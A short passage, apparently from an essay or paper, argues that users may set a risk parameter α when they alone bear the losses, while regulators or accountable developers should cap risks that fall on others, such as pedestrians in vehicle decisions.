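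Users have the best claim to choose α when they alone bear the losses. A passenger can accept a greater risk of arriving late, but has no authority to accept a greater risk of hitting pedestrians. When other people could be harmed, regulators or developers who answer to the public should limit that risk, and users should choose α only within the limit.
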